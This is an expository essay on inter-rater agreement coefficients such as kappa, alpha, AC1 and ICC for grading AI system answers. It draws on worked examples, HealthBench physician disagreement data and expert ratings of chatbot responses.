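Here n is the number of raters and nᵢⱼ is the number who put answer i in category j. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all answers. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all grades.

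Suppose a third journalist, Carla, grades the strong assistant too. She flags the five answers that both colleagues flagged and five of the ten they disagreed about. All three agree on 90 answers and split two to one on the other ten, where only one of the three pairs of graders agrees. Pₒ is 0.933, Pₑ is still 0.82, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.63. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, which has caused much confusion, according to Artstein and Poesio. It requires the same number of grades for every answer.

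Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer. Dₑ is the average disagreement between grades paired at random, regardless of which answer they belong to. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Ana and Ben gave the strong assistant 200 grades, 20 of them flags. They disagreed on 10 answers out of 100, so Dₒ is 0.10. Dₑ is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. The formula uses 199 because a grade can't be paired with itself, and this makes alpha slightly higher than pi. For the weak assistant, alpha is 0.80. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing a coefficient, James (2026) mistakenly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two raters grade everything. The two differ in the version with a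 stricter Ana, where kappa rises to 0.46 while alpha stays at 0.45.

Because alpha works with pairs of grades, it can handle missing grades. An answer with four grades contributes more pairs than an answer with two, and Krippendorff weights the pairs so that each grade counts once. An answer with a single grade has no pairs, so it is left out. In his worked example, four observers leave 7 of 48 cells empty, and alpha uses 40 of the 41 grades they gave.

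Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale of "none", "minor" and "significant", a split between "none" and "significant" can count more than one between neighbouring grades. The analyst multiplies each disagreement by a weight before calculating Dₒ and Dₑ. For unordered categories, the weight is 1 for any mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For ranked grades, it is a squared distance that depends on how many ratings fall between the two grades, including half of those at each end. Cohen's weighted kappa similarly weights disagreements between two raters.

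Weights can change the result a great deal. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when the categories were treated as unordered and 0.76 when they were treated as ranked, because most disagreements were between neighbouring ranks.

This leniency can mislead when the headline figure in a study of AI errors counts only significant ones. Graders who are divided between "minor" and "significant" then disagree about whether the answer fails, but ranked weights treat this as a small disagreement. Organisers should therefore also calculate alpha with the grades reduced to "significant" and "not significant".

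### Why kappa falls as AI systems improve

Ana and Ben agreed equally often about both assistants, but kappa is much lower for the strong one because Ben repeated a smaller share of Ana's flags. Artstein and Poesio's algebra shows that, when two raters flag equally often, kappa is the share of answers flagged by one rater that the other also flags, minus the share of answers passed by the first rater that the other flags. For the weak assistant, Ben flagged 45 of the 50 answers Ana flagged and 5 of the 50 she passed, so kappa is 90% − 10%, or 0.80. For the strong assistant, he flagged only 5 of the 10 she flagged and 5 of the 90 she passed, so kappa is 50% − 5.6%, or 0.44.

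Artstein and Poesio conclude that the low value is justified. Raters are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart. When almost every answer is fine, two raters can agree on nearly all of them without showing that they can recognise a bad one. An organiser who wants to know which of the strong assistant's answers failed should worry that Ben disagrees with half of the failures Ana marked.

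Still, Ana and Ben haven't necessarily become worse at grading. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows why with a simple model. Suppose each rater grades 94.7% of answers correctly, whether or not the answer contains an error, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree on 90% of answers however many errors the assistant makes, but kappa will fall as errors become rarer. The last column shows AC1, Gwet's coefficient.

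| Answers that really contain an error | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Under this model, Ana and Ben's grades for the strong assistant are what we would expect if just over 5% of its answers contained an error. Each of them flagged 10% of the answers, so about half of their flags were false alarms. They also raised false alarms when grading the weak assistant, but its real errors greatly outnumbered those false alarms.

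Kappa therefore depends on both the raters and the material. If a team keeps the same codebook and raters while AI systems improve, it can expect kappa to fall from year to year. To keep kappa at 0.80 when 5% of answers contain an error, Ana and Ben would each have to grade 98.9% of answers correctly. If only 1% of answers contained an error, they would each need to grade 99.75% correctly. Raters who grade single claims need to be more accurate still, because false claims are rarer than faulty answers. In NewsBench, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's claims were false.

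### The dispute over what counts as chance

In 1990 the clinical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, as it is for the strong assistant. It can also rise when the raters use the categories in different proportions, as it did when Ana became stricter. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* analyses both paradoxes for tables with two raters and two categories.

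Gwet's example of the first paradox is more extreme. Two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet considers this absurd, since the raters obviously agree well. A sceptic could reply that the raters put seven people in the rare category between them and didn't agree on any of them. If that category were "significant error", the organisers would have no error that both raters had confirmed.

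Gwet argues that kappa and pi overstate chance agreement because they treat every grade as a potential guess. In his account, raters guess only when they are unsure, and otherwise grade correctly. If at least one rater guesses between two categories, the chance that they match is one half. He estimates how often guessing happens from how evenly the raters use the categories, on the reasoning that a lot of guessing would push the split towards 50–50. With p as the average share of answers flagged, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is the chance agreement:

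AC1 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For the weak assistant, Pₑ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the strong assistant, Pₑ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. In Gwet's example of the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

AC1 also has a serious weakness, because it can be high even when raters are guessing. Suppose Ana and Ben skip the reading and each flag ten of the strong assistant's answers at random. They will agree on about 82 answers, and kappa will be about 0. AC1 will be about 0.78, because its formula gives a low estimate of chance agreement when the split is lopsided. A high AC1 is therefore poor evidence that raters can find rare errors.

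Kappa's model of chance is also unrealistic, since nobody grades by drawing lots to fill a quota of ten errors. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 coefficients and identified 24 assumptions, many of them previously unexamined. They illustrated these with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities", and argued that the field needed a new index. According to *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a later contribution to the dispute, Zhao, Liu and Deng found unrealistic assumptions about raters behind every coefficient, with the most behind Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries were "artifacts of being led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language".

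Krippendorff and his critics disagree about what a coefficient should measure. Krippendorff wants to know whether the data can be relied on to distinguish between the things being studied. If almost all the answers fall in one category, the grades contain too little information to show this, so a low alpha is a fair warning. His critics want to know how consistently raters grade, and they see no reason why careful raters should score badly just because most of the answers are good.

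Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, a response to Krippendorff, add that the chance term should rise with difficulty because people guess more when a task is hard, but they report that alpha's falls. They also object that alpha goes down as the sample grows, even if nothing else changes. It does, but only slightly. Alpha exceeds pi by (1 − π)/2n, where n is the number of answers, which is less than 0.003 for Ana and Ben's 100 answers.

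Experiments haven't shown clearly which coefficient is best. *Why agreement estimators fail to estimate their estimands* (2013) compared the coefficients' chance terms with observed chance agreement. Chance agreement rose with task difficulty, but AC1's chance term didn't change, and those of kappa, pi and alpha fell. Feng and Zhao, by contrast, report that AC1's chance term rises strongly with difficulty. A simulation in *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* (2013) found that Maxwell's R.E., which is S with two categories, was the coefficient least affected by rare categories and differences between raters. But with two categories, S is just twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. It is stable because this formula leaves out how common errors are, and it would be 0.64 for Ana and Ben's random flags.

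Krippendorff's question seems more relevant to a published error rate, because the rate depends on which answers fail. A low kappa or alpha still matters when AC1 is high. But a low kappa can occur even when raters are careful, so papers should report the underlying counts with it. The most informative of these may be the share of one rater's flags that the other repeats, which is 90% for the weak assistant and 50% for the strong one.

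### Where the cut-offs come from

The most common thresholds are Krippendorff's. In the first edition of his textbook, published in 1980, he observed that content analysts' correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. He suggested that values between 0.67 and 0.8 could support tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, Jean Carletta introduced both figures to language technology in 1996, and people in the field came to treat them as a rule. Krippendorff's remarks about 0.67 had been "highly tentative and cautious", and he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

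The labels "substantial" and "almost perfect" come from medical statistics. In 1977 J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values of kappa up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. A medical researcher would call a kappa of 0.65 "substantial", while a strict content analyst would consider it too low even for tentative conclusions. Ana and Ben's agreement on the strong assistant's answers is "moderate" if the organisers report kappa and "almost perfect" if they report AC1.

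People still use the cut-offs to judge AI evaluations. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), for example, treats 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold when it assesses the consistency of automated graders. But kappa and alpha fall as errors become rarer, so a fixed cut-off is harder to meet when the system being graded is good. In Gwet's model, raters who grade 94.7% of answers correctly score 0.80 when half the answers contain errors, but below 0.667 when fewer than about 15% do.

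A cut-off also can't show whether disagreements are random. For a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items with known labels, added mistakes of the kind human raters make, and trained a neural network on the result. When the mistakes were random, the network did better on the true labels than its test scores suggested, even when kappa was low. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores overstated its performance, in some cases with kappa above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can guarantee good data.

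Their point also applies to error rates. Suppose Ana alone flagged all ten disputed answers from the weak assistant. Alpha would still be 0.80, which meets the usual standard, but Ana's error rate would be 55% and Ben's 45%. If the ten disagreements were evenly split, both would report 50%. The cut-offs are a useful reason to look harder at low values, but readers can infer little from an alpha of 0.80 about how far off the published percentage might be.

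### Intervals, and how many answers to grade twice

A coefficient calculated from 100 answers only estimates the raters' agreement on all the answers. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for the new set, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

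The interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the weak assistant and from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for the strong one, although the number of answers is the same. The strong assistant's interval is wider because only 15 of its answers received any flag, and kappa depends mostly on those. Reporting only "κ = 0.44" for the strong assistant would hide that the data fit almost anything from near-random flagging to fairly good agreement.

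Published intervals can be wide even for categories that aren't rare. The tutorial *Inter-Annotator Agreement* reports that raters for the paper *How People Use ChatGPT* labelled 149 items as work-related or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.66, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.76, so the agreement could be "moderate" or "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The resampling should draw independent units. If four assistants answer the same question, a rater's misunderstanding of the topic may affect all four grades, so the resampling should draw questions rather than answers. Hayes and Krippendorff's software draws pairs of grades, which in their newspaper example gave an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around an alpha of 0.76. But pairs from the same article aren't independent, so the interval is probably too narrow.

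Bootstrapping the answers, even correctly, shows only how the result might vary with other answers and the same raters. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual methods ignore the extra uncertainty from the choice of raters. If Ana and Ben happen to think alike, having them grade another 1,000 answers won't show whether other raters would agree less.

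The number of answers to grade twice depends on how rare errors are and how precise the result should be. To estimate kappa to within about 0.1, Ana and Ben would need about 140 answers from the weak assistant but more than 800 from the strong one. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, give a much lower minimum of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. Their minimum is for the standard significance test to be valid, and that test can show that raters agree more than they would by chance, but not that they agree well.

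Artstein and Poesio pass on another rule from Krippendorff, that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each rater flags half the answers, 20 answers are enough. If each flags a tenth, both will flag the same answer by chance only once in 100, so the sample needs 500 answers. If each flags 1%, it needs 50,000, more than a panel of experts will realistically grade. A practical alternative is to add answers that look suspicious, such as those flagged by an automated grader. The resulting kappa applies to that enriched sample and will usually be higher than it would be for ordinary answers.

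### Scores and the average of several raters

When raters give numerical scores, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. The formula has no separate term for chance. The ICC is zero if scores for the same answer differ as much as scores for different answers.

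James lists six forms of the ICC, two for each of three types. ICC(1) is for designs in which each answer gets a different set of raters, so a rater's strictness can't be separated from other noise. ICC(2) is for designs in which the same raters grade every answer and are treated as a sample from a larger population. It counts differences in strictness as disagreement. ICC(3) also needs the same raters throughout but excludes those differences. If Ben always gave one point less than Ana, ICC(3) would be a perfect 1 and ICC(2) would be lower. Each type has one form for a single rater's score and another for the average of several raters' scores.

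Rare errors lower the ICC too. According to *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, pi and kappa are intraclass correlations under certain models. If Ana and Ben's flags count as 1 and their passes as 0, ICC(1) is 0.80 for the weak assistant and 0.45 for the strong one. The strong assistant's answers differ less from one another, so the raters' disagreements make up a larger share of the variance.

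Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater's reliability is r:

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The ICCs that Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* match the formula. Four raters scored 60 AI-written interpretations of interview excerpts, with three raters for each. For accuracy of interpretation, the ICC was 0.545 for a single rater and 0.782 for the average of three, and the formula gives 3 × 0.545 / (1 + 2 × 0.545) = 0.782. For the other two criteria, the ICC was 0.492 for a single rater and 0.744 for the average, which also matches.

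Han and colleagues used ICC(3), although the trio of raters rotated from item to item. An item scored by the strictest rater would have a lower average, and ICC(3) excludes such differences between raters. ICC(1) would have suited the design better and might have given lower values.

The formula also gives the number of raters a study needs. With a starting reliability of 0.545, averaging four raters would raise it above 0.80, but reaching 0.90 would take eight. If the organisers score each answer by the share of raters who flag it, three raters would raise the strong assistant's reliability from 0.45 to 0.71, and five would raise it to 0.80.

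The calculation assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent, so averaging won't remove a mistake they all share. The higher figure applies only to answers scored by several raters. If three raters score 100 answers and one rater scores the remaining 3,000, the single-rater value applies to those 3,000.

### Which coefficient suits which design

The choice of coefficient depends first on the kind of grade, then on which raters grade which items. Marked passages need a different approach because there is no fixed list of units, so the passages that both raters left unmarked can't be counted. James describes two measures for marked passages. The F1 score is twice the number of passages that both raters marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. Gamma aligns the two raters' passages and corrects for chance. If the grades come from a rubric, each criterion needs its own coefficient,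 because high agreement on one criterion can hide low agreement on another when they are combined.

| Design | Suitable coefficient | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories, no gaps | Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa | Kappa can rise when one rater is stricter |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, equal numbers of grades | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Check whether one pair of raters is responsible for most disagreements |
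| Ordered grades or missing grades | Krippendorff's alpha with suitable weights | Calculate it separately for "significant" against everything else |
| Very few errors | Krippendorff's alpha, with the share of flags that the other rater repeats | AC1 can be high even if the flags are random |
| Numerical scores, same raters throughout | ICC(2) | ICC(3) leaves out differences in strictness |
| Numerical scores, different raters for each answer | ICC(1) | Use the version for averages only if the final score is an average |
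| Marked passages | F1 or gamma | Decide beforehand how much overlap counts as a match |

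## Why experts disagree: evidence from physicians

A coefficient such as alpha measures how much raters disagree but not why. An ambiguous answer, a strict rater and a careless slip can all lower it by the same amount, and each needs a different remedy. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces labelling errors to the item, the rater and the occasion, and illustrates them with claims that two people check twice. The claim that a recent study "proves that coffee cures depression" is so unclear that it could confuse any rater. A rater without medical knowledge may wrongly reject the claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures both times. A tired rater may get the order of the planets right one day and wrong the next.

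To tell these causes apart, researchers need many grades from many raters who follow the same rules. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI systems on health questions, provides such grades from physicians.

### What the physicians graded

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that her daughter has a fever of 39°C and asks what to give her. The chatbot suggests fluids and paracetamol, and a doctor's visit if the fever lasts three days. A physician reads the exchange and marks a single criterion, such as whether the response refers the user to emergency care when necessary, as "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) call this unit, one criterion applied to one response, a case.

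The analysis covered 60,896 yes-or-no grades that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases using 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Most cases (94%) had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then used variance decomposition to look for the source of the differences. Variance measures how widely grades spread around their average, with "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0. If some physicians grade 90% of cases as "met" and others only 60% of similar cases, knowing who graded a case helps predict its grade, so part of the variance is attributed to the physician. If nearly every response meets one criterion and few meet another, part is attributed to the criterion. The residual is the variance that neither explains.

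Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%. Although small, the physicians' share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in the pass rate. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would therefore fail about 31% of cases, and one equally lenient would fail about 18%. These differences largely cancel out across 186 physicians, but they might not in a study with three.

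### Leniency and reactions to particular cases

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted differences between judges into two kinds. "Level noise" is the steady difference between strict and lenient judges, or rater severity. "Pattern noise" comes from judges' individual reactions to particular cases. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, repeat the book's example of judges who are harsh in general but relatively lenient towards white-collar criminals. The two kinds add up as squares, according to *Precision in the Face of Noise*:

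system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise includes "occasion noise", the effect of passing circumstances. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stable pattern in a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. It would be occasion noise if the same doctor, running late in clinic, told another patient that the pain was only a muscle strain.

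Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% with pattern noise, including occasion noise. The 81.8% overstates pattern noise because their model has no term for the individual case. If one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, two physicians who agree completely will still grade the two responses differently, and that difference ends up in the residual. Kejriwal and colleagues describe the same problem. If everyone agrees that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, one definition of pattern noise gives 0.49 despite the complete agreement.

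The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians who graded the same case differed 22% of the time. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance, and differences between cases on which physicians agree account for the other 39%. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that half of the criterion's share moves to a separate term if the model allows each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, so that half also reflects steady differences between raters.

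| Source of variance in the grades | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences between cases on which physicians agree | 39% |
| Physicians' overall leniency | 2% |
| Physicians' leniency on particular criteria | 8% |
| All other disagreement about the same case | 51% |

On this estimate, steady differences between physicians cause about a sixth of their disagreement. Most of the disagreement still depends on the particular case, so the main finding holds, but about half of the variance needs explaining rather than four fifths.

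The 39% is also, in effect, HealthBench's intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, so it can be compared with the ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another medical benchmark, MedHELM. The two groups of clinicians agreed about equally well. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with their 2.4%, but the 2.4% is the raters' share of the variance, whereas the ICC is the answers' share.

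### What divides physicians

The criterion helps predict whether a response passes, but it accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in physicians' disagreement, depending on the model.

Physicians split most often on borderline responses. Where they passed a response more than 94% of the time, they split on 1.9% of cases, and where they passed it less than half the time, they split on 38.5%. The fitted curve for disagreement is an inverted U, with more agreement at both ends. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because two physicians who each independently have a 50% chance of passing a response will split half the time, whereas two with a 94% chance will split 11% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a quality score that left out the grades in question. The share of variation the score explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, but the effect remained.

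The most useful result is about missing information. HealthBench has 8,526 cases with tags for the kind of uncertainty in the user's message. Physicians agreed on these tags in a separate process.

| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

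The odds of a split are the number of cases with a split divided by the number without. They are 0.39 when information is missing and 0.15 when nothing is uncertain, which gives the ratio of 2.55. The parent's question about fever shows how missing information might lead to a split. She didn't give her daughter's age, and a fever of 39°C can be an emergency in a two-month-old but usually isn't in a seven-year-old. A physician who pictures the baby will fail the chatbot's response, and one who pictures the older child may pass it.

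More surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled also agree that a good response should admit it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is still possible.

These comparisons include no reported adjustment for the criterion being graded. Across HealthBench's themes, disagreement ranges from 19% for hedging to 30% for context seeking. If physicians more often graded responses to vague messages on whether the chatbot asked for more context, some of the extra disagreement may come from that criterion being harder to grade.

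Few other factors helped explain the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign each message to a medical specialty, and no two specialties differed significantly in how often physicians split after correction for multiple comparisons. Physicians didn't split less often when they graded within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Physicians split slightly more often on criteria that call for a value judgment than on factual or procedural ones.

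Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict splits from simple text features, such as the length of the response, and from embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers. They measured how often each method ranked a split case above a unanimous one, which random guessing would do half the time. Text features did so 58% of the time, and embeddings did so 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

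### Is the ceiling structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on physicians' agreement is "largely structural", because nothing they tested explains more than a few per cent of the disagreement. They think evaluators can fix missing information, but they expect a small gain, since the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits.

That percentage understates the potential gain from filling in the missing information. If doing so lowered the split rate in those 3,420 cases to 13.2%, the rate in cases without uncertainty, the rate across all the tagged cases would fall from 19% to 13%, or nearly a third fewer splits. Even if a tag is a poor predictor of which individual cases will split, many of the splits in the group it marks may be avoidable. The calculation assumes that the missing information causes the splits. An experiment could test this by giving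 the child's age to one group of physicians and withholding it from another.

A large residual shows only that specialty, wording and the other recorded features don't capture the cause of the remaining disagreement, which could still be reducible. The physicians' grades came without reasons. NewsBench's experts wrote down their reasons, and from these the team learned that most disagreements were about strictness.

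Some evidence suggests that rewriting criteria doesn't help, but it comes from AI models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria that five automated graders disagreed on most. On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't detectably change the graders' agreement with one another or with physicians. But the procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, and the physicians never graded with the new versions, so the result is weak evidence about whether clearer criteria would help human graders.

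The biggest gap in the data is that no physician graded the same case twice. A disagreement may reflect two settled medical opinions, or it may come from a physician who skimmed the response or would have graded it differently the next morning. If all 186 physicians held identical views but each made a random error on about one case in eight, they would still disagree on 22% of cases.

Research in other parts of medicine suggests that such changes are common, but that their frequency varies greatly with the task. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after at least several months repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that fall short of cancer. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, trained pathologists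 judged twice, on different days, whether tumour samples passed a fixed cut-off. They repeated their own verdict 96% of the time for one cut-off and 91% for the other.

The same test would be easy to run on HealthBench. Dividing the rate at which physicians contradict themselves by the rate at which they contradict each other gives the share of disagreement due to temporary causes. If physicians reversed themselves on 9% of cases, as the pathologists did at the harder cut-off, that share would be about 40%. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, and they list repeat grading first under future work.

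Having annotators review labels can also separate mistakes from settled opinions. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Two months later, they judged their own and one another's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. After the researchers removed the labels that failed this review, far fewer items had more than one label. Some of the disagreements were real differences of interpretation, but many came from errors. It is therefore premature to call HealthBench's residual disagreement structural.

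### When the rater matters more

HealthBench's narrow questions may also be part of the reason physicians account for so little of the variance. On broader questions, differences between raters can dominate. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response on five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across these qualities.

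Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", meaning whether the response made the AI system's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, while a second gave an average of 3.8. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second rated 4. Interviews revealed that the first psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that the response came from an AI and not a professional, while the second was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

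Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible" conflict of values, which seems only partly right. A codebook could ask separately whether the response contains an explicit reminder and whether it recommends professional help, and the psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether a response without the reminder is good enough, and any rule that settled this would be the organisers' own value judgment.

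Experts can disagree even more widely on severity scales. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how safely chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide. The most common disagreement, at 27.5% of all disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. HealthBench's finding that physicians split over borderline responses may therefore not apply to scales like this one.

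But the number of grades on the scale isn't the whole explanation. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) also used a five-point scale in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, and differences between raters accounted for only 1.1% of the variance. Their four raters compared people's answers about COVID-19 with official guidance, so they had an external standard. They were also students at the same university, which may have made them more alike than four physicians from different countries would be.

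Physicians, too, seem to agree more when the question is more factual. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions. The published ICCs of 0.75 to 0.94 describe the reliability of the five experts' average score. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.76 for Western diagnoses but 0.37 for instructions on how to take the medicine.

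A journalist deciding whether an error is "significant" is more like the psychiatrists than like raters who have official guidance. HealthBench's 2.4% is therefore no reason to assume that differences in strictness are negligible when raters have to decide how severe an error must be to count.

### Keep the disagreement or remove it?

Baden and colleagues argue that a split between raters can correctly reflect an ambiguous text. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had already argued that disagreement is "not noise but signal". They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. All the raters agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. They disagreed about a sentence describing the wartime use of DDT against insects that spread typhus, at a time when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can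 infer from that sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't say so, and the raters' disagreement showed that it was the vaguer of the two. Like Baden and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty object to raising agreement with tighter rules, which they call "perfuming the agreement scores".

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) likewise argues that differing labels contain information that researchers shouldn't discard. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, apply the idea to testing AI systems. If three of ten physicians would pass a response, a single reference label of "fail" hides their view.

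A factual claim is true or false even when raters disagree about it. The regional transport authority closed the Lindhaven bridge, even if nine out of ten raters believe the council did. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out that disagreement can be a sign of error when only one label can be correct.

Aroyo and Welty reject this reply in principle because they hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. But one of their own examples counts against this view. Medical experts marked a sentence as stating that haemophilia causes a certain joint disease, when it stated only that a physician first identified a relationship between the two. The experts knew about the causal link and read it into the text. Aroyo and Welty present this as a weakness of expert raters, which makes sense only if there is a fact about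 what the sentence expresses that experts can get wrong.

Their case is stronger for ambiguous wording and value judgments, and a single grade can involve both facts and values. Whether the chatbot mentioned emergency care is a question of fact, so if two physicians disagree about it, one has misread the response and the organisers should correct the grade. If they disagree because each imagined a child of a different age, the organisers should add the age to the case, or record that the response is safe for one reader and dangerous for another. If they know the age but disagree about how small a risk justifies a night in the emergency department, neither has made a mistake. A majority vote would only conceal that value judgment, but the organisers can set a threshold in the codebook or publish the failure rate under each view.

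The grading form can hide this last kind of disagreement, because a physician who considers both "met" and "not met" defensible still has to tick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates the effect of forced choices from rater error by modelling the full set of grades a rater would endorse.

*AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems recognise how urgently a patient needs care. A system has to give the physicians' answer when they agree on a case, but when they disagree, the benchmark measures how well the system's answers reflect the physicians' uncertainty.

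This approach needs more raters than HealthBench has for most of its cases. If physicians are evenly divided over a response, two chosen at random will agree half the time. If only one in ten objects to it, two will disagree 18% of the time. Two grades therefore can't show whether physicians are widely divided over a case or only a few object. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of opinions on their medical sentences stabilized only with 15 to 20 raters per sentence.

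## A study by 22 broadcasters in 14 languages

OpenAI collected all of HealthBench's grades itself, but the EBU and the BBC divided the grading among 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries when they tested AI assistants on news questions in 2025. Their study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, produced the widely quoted figure that 45% of AI answers about the news have a significant problem. It also shows what can happen when many newsrooms separately apply the same severity threshold.

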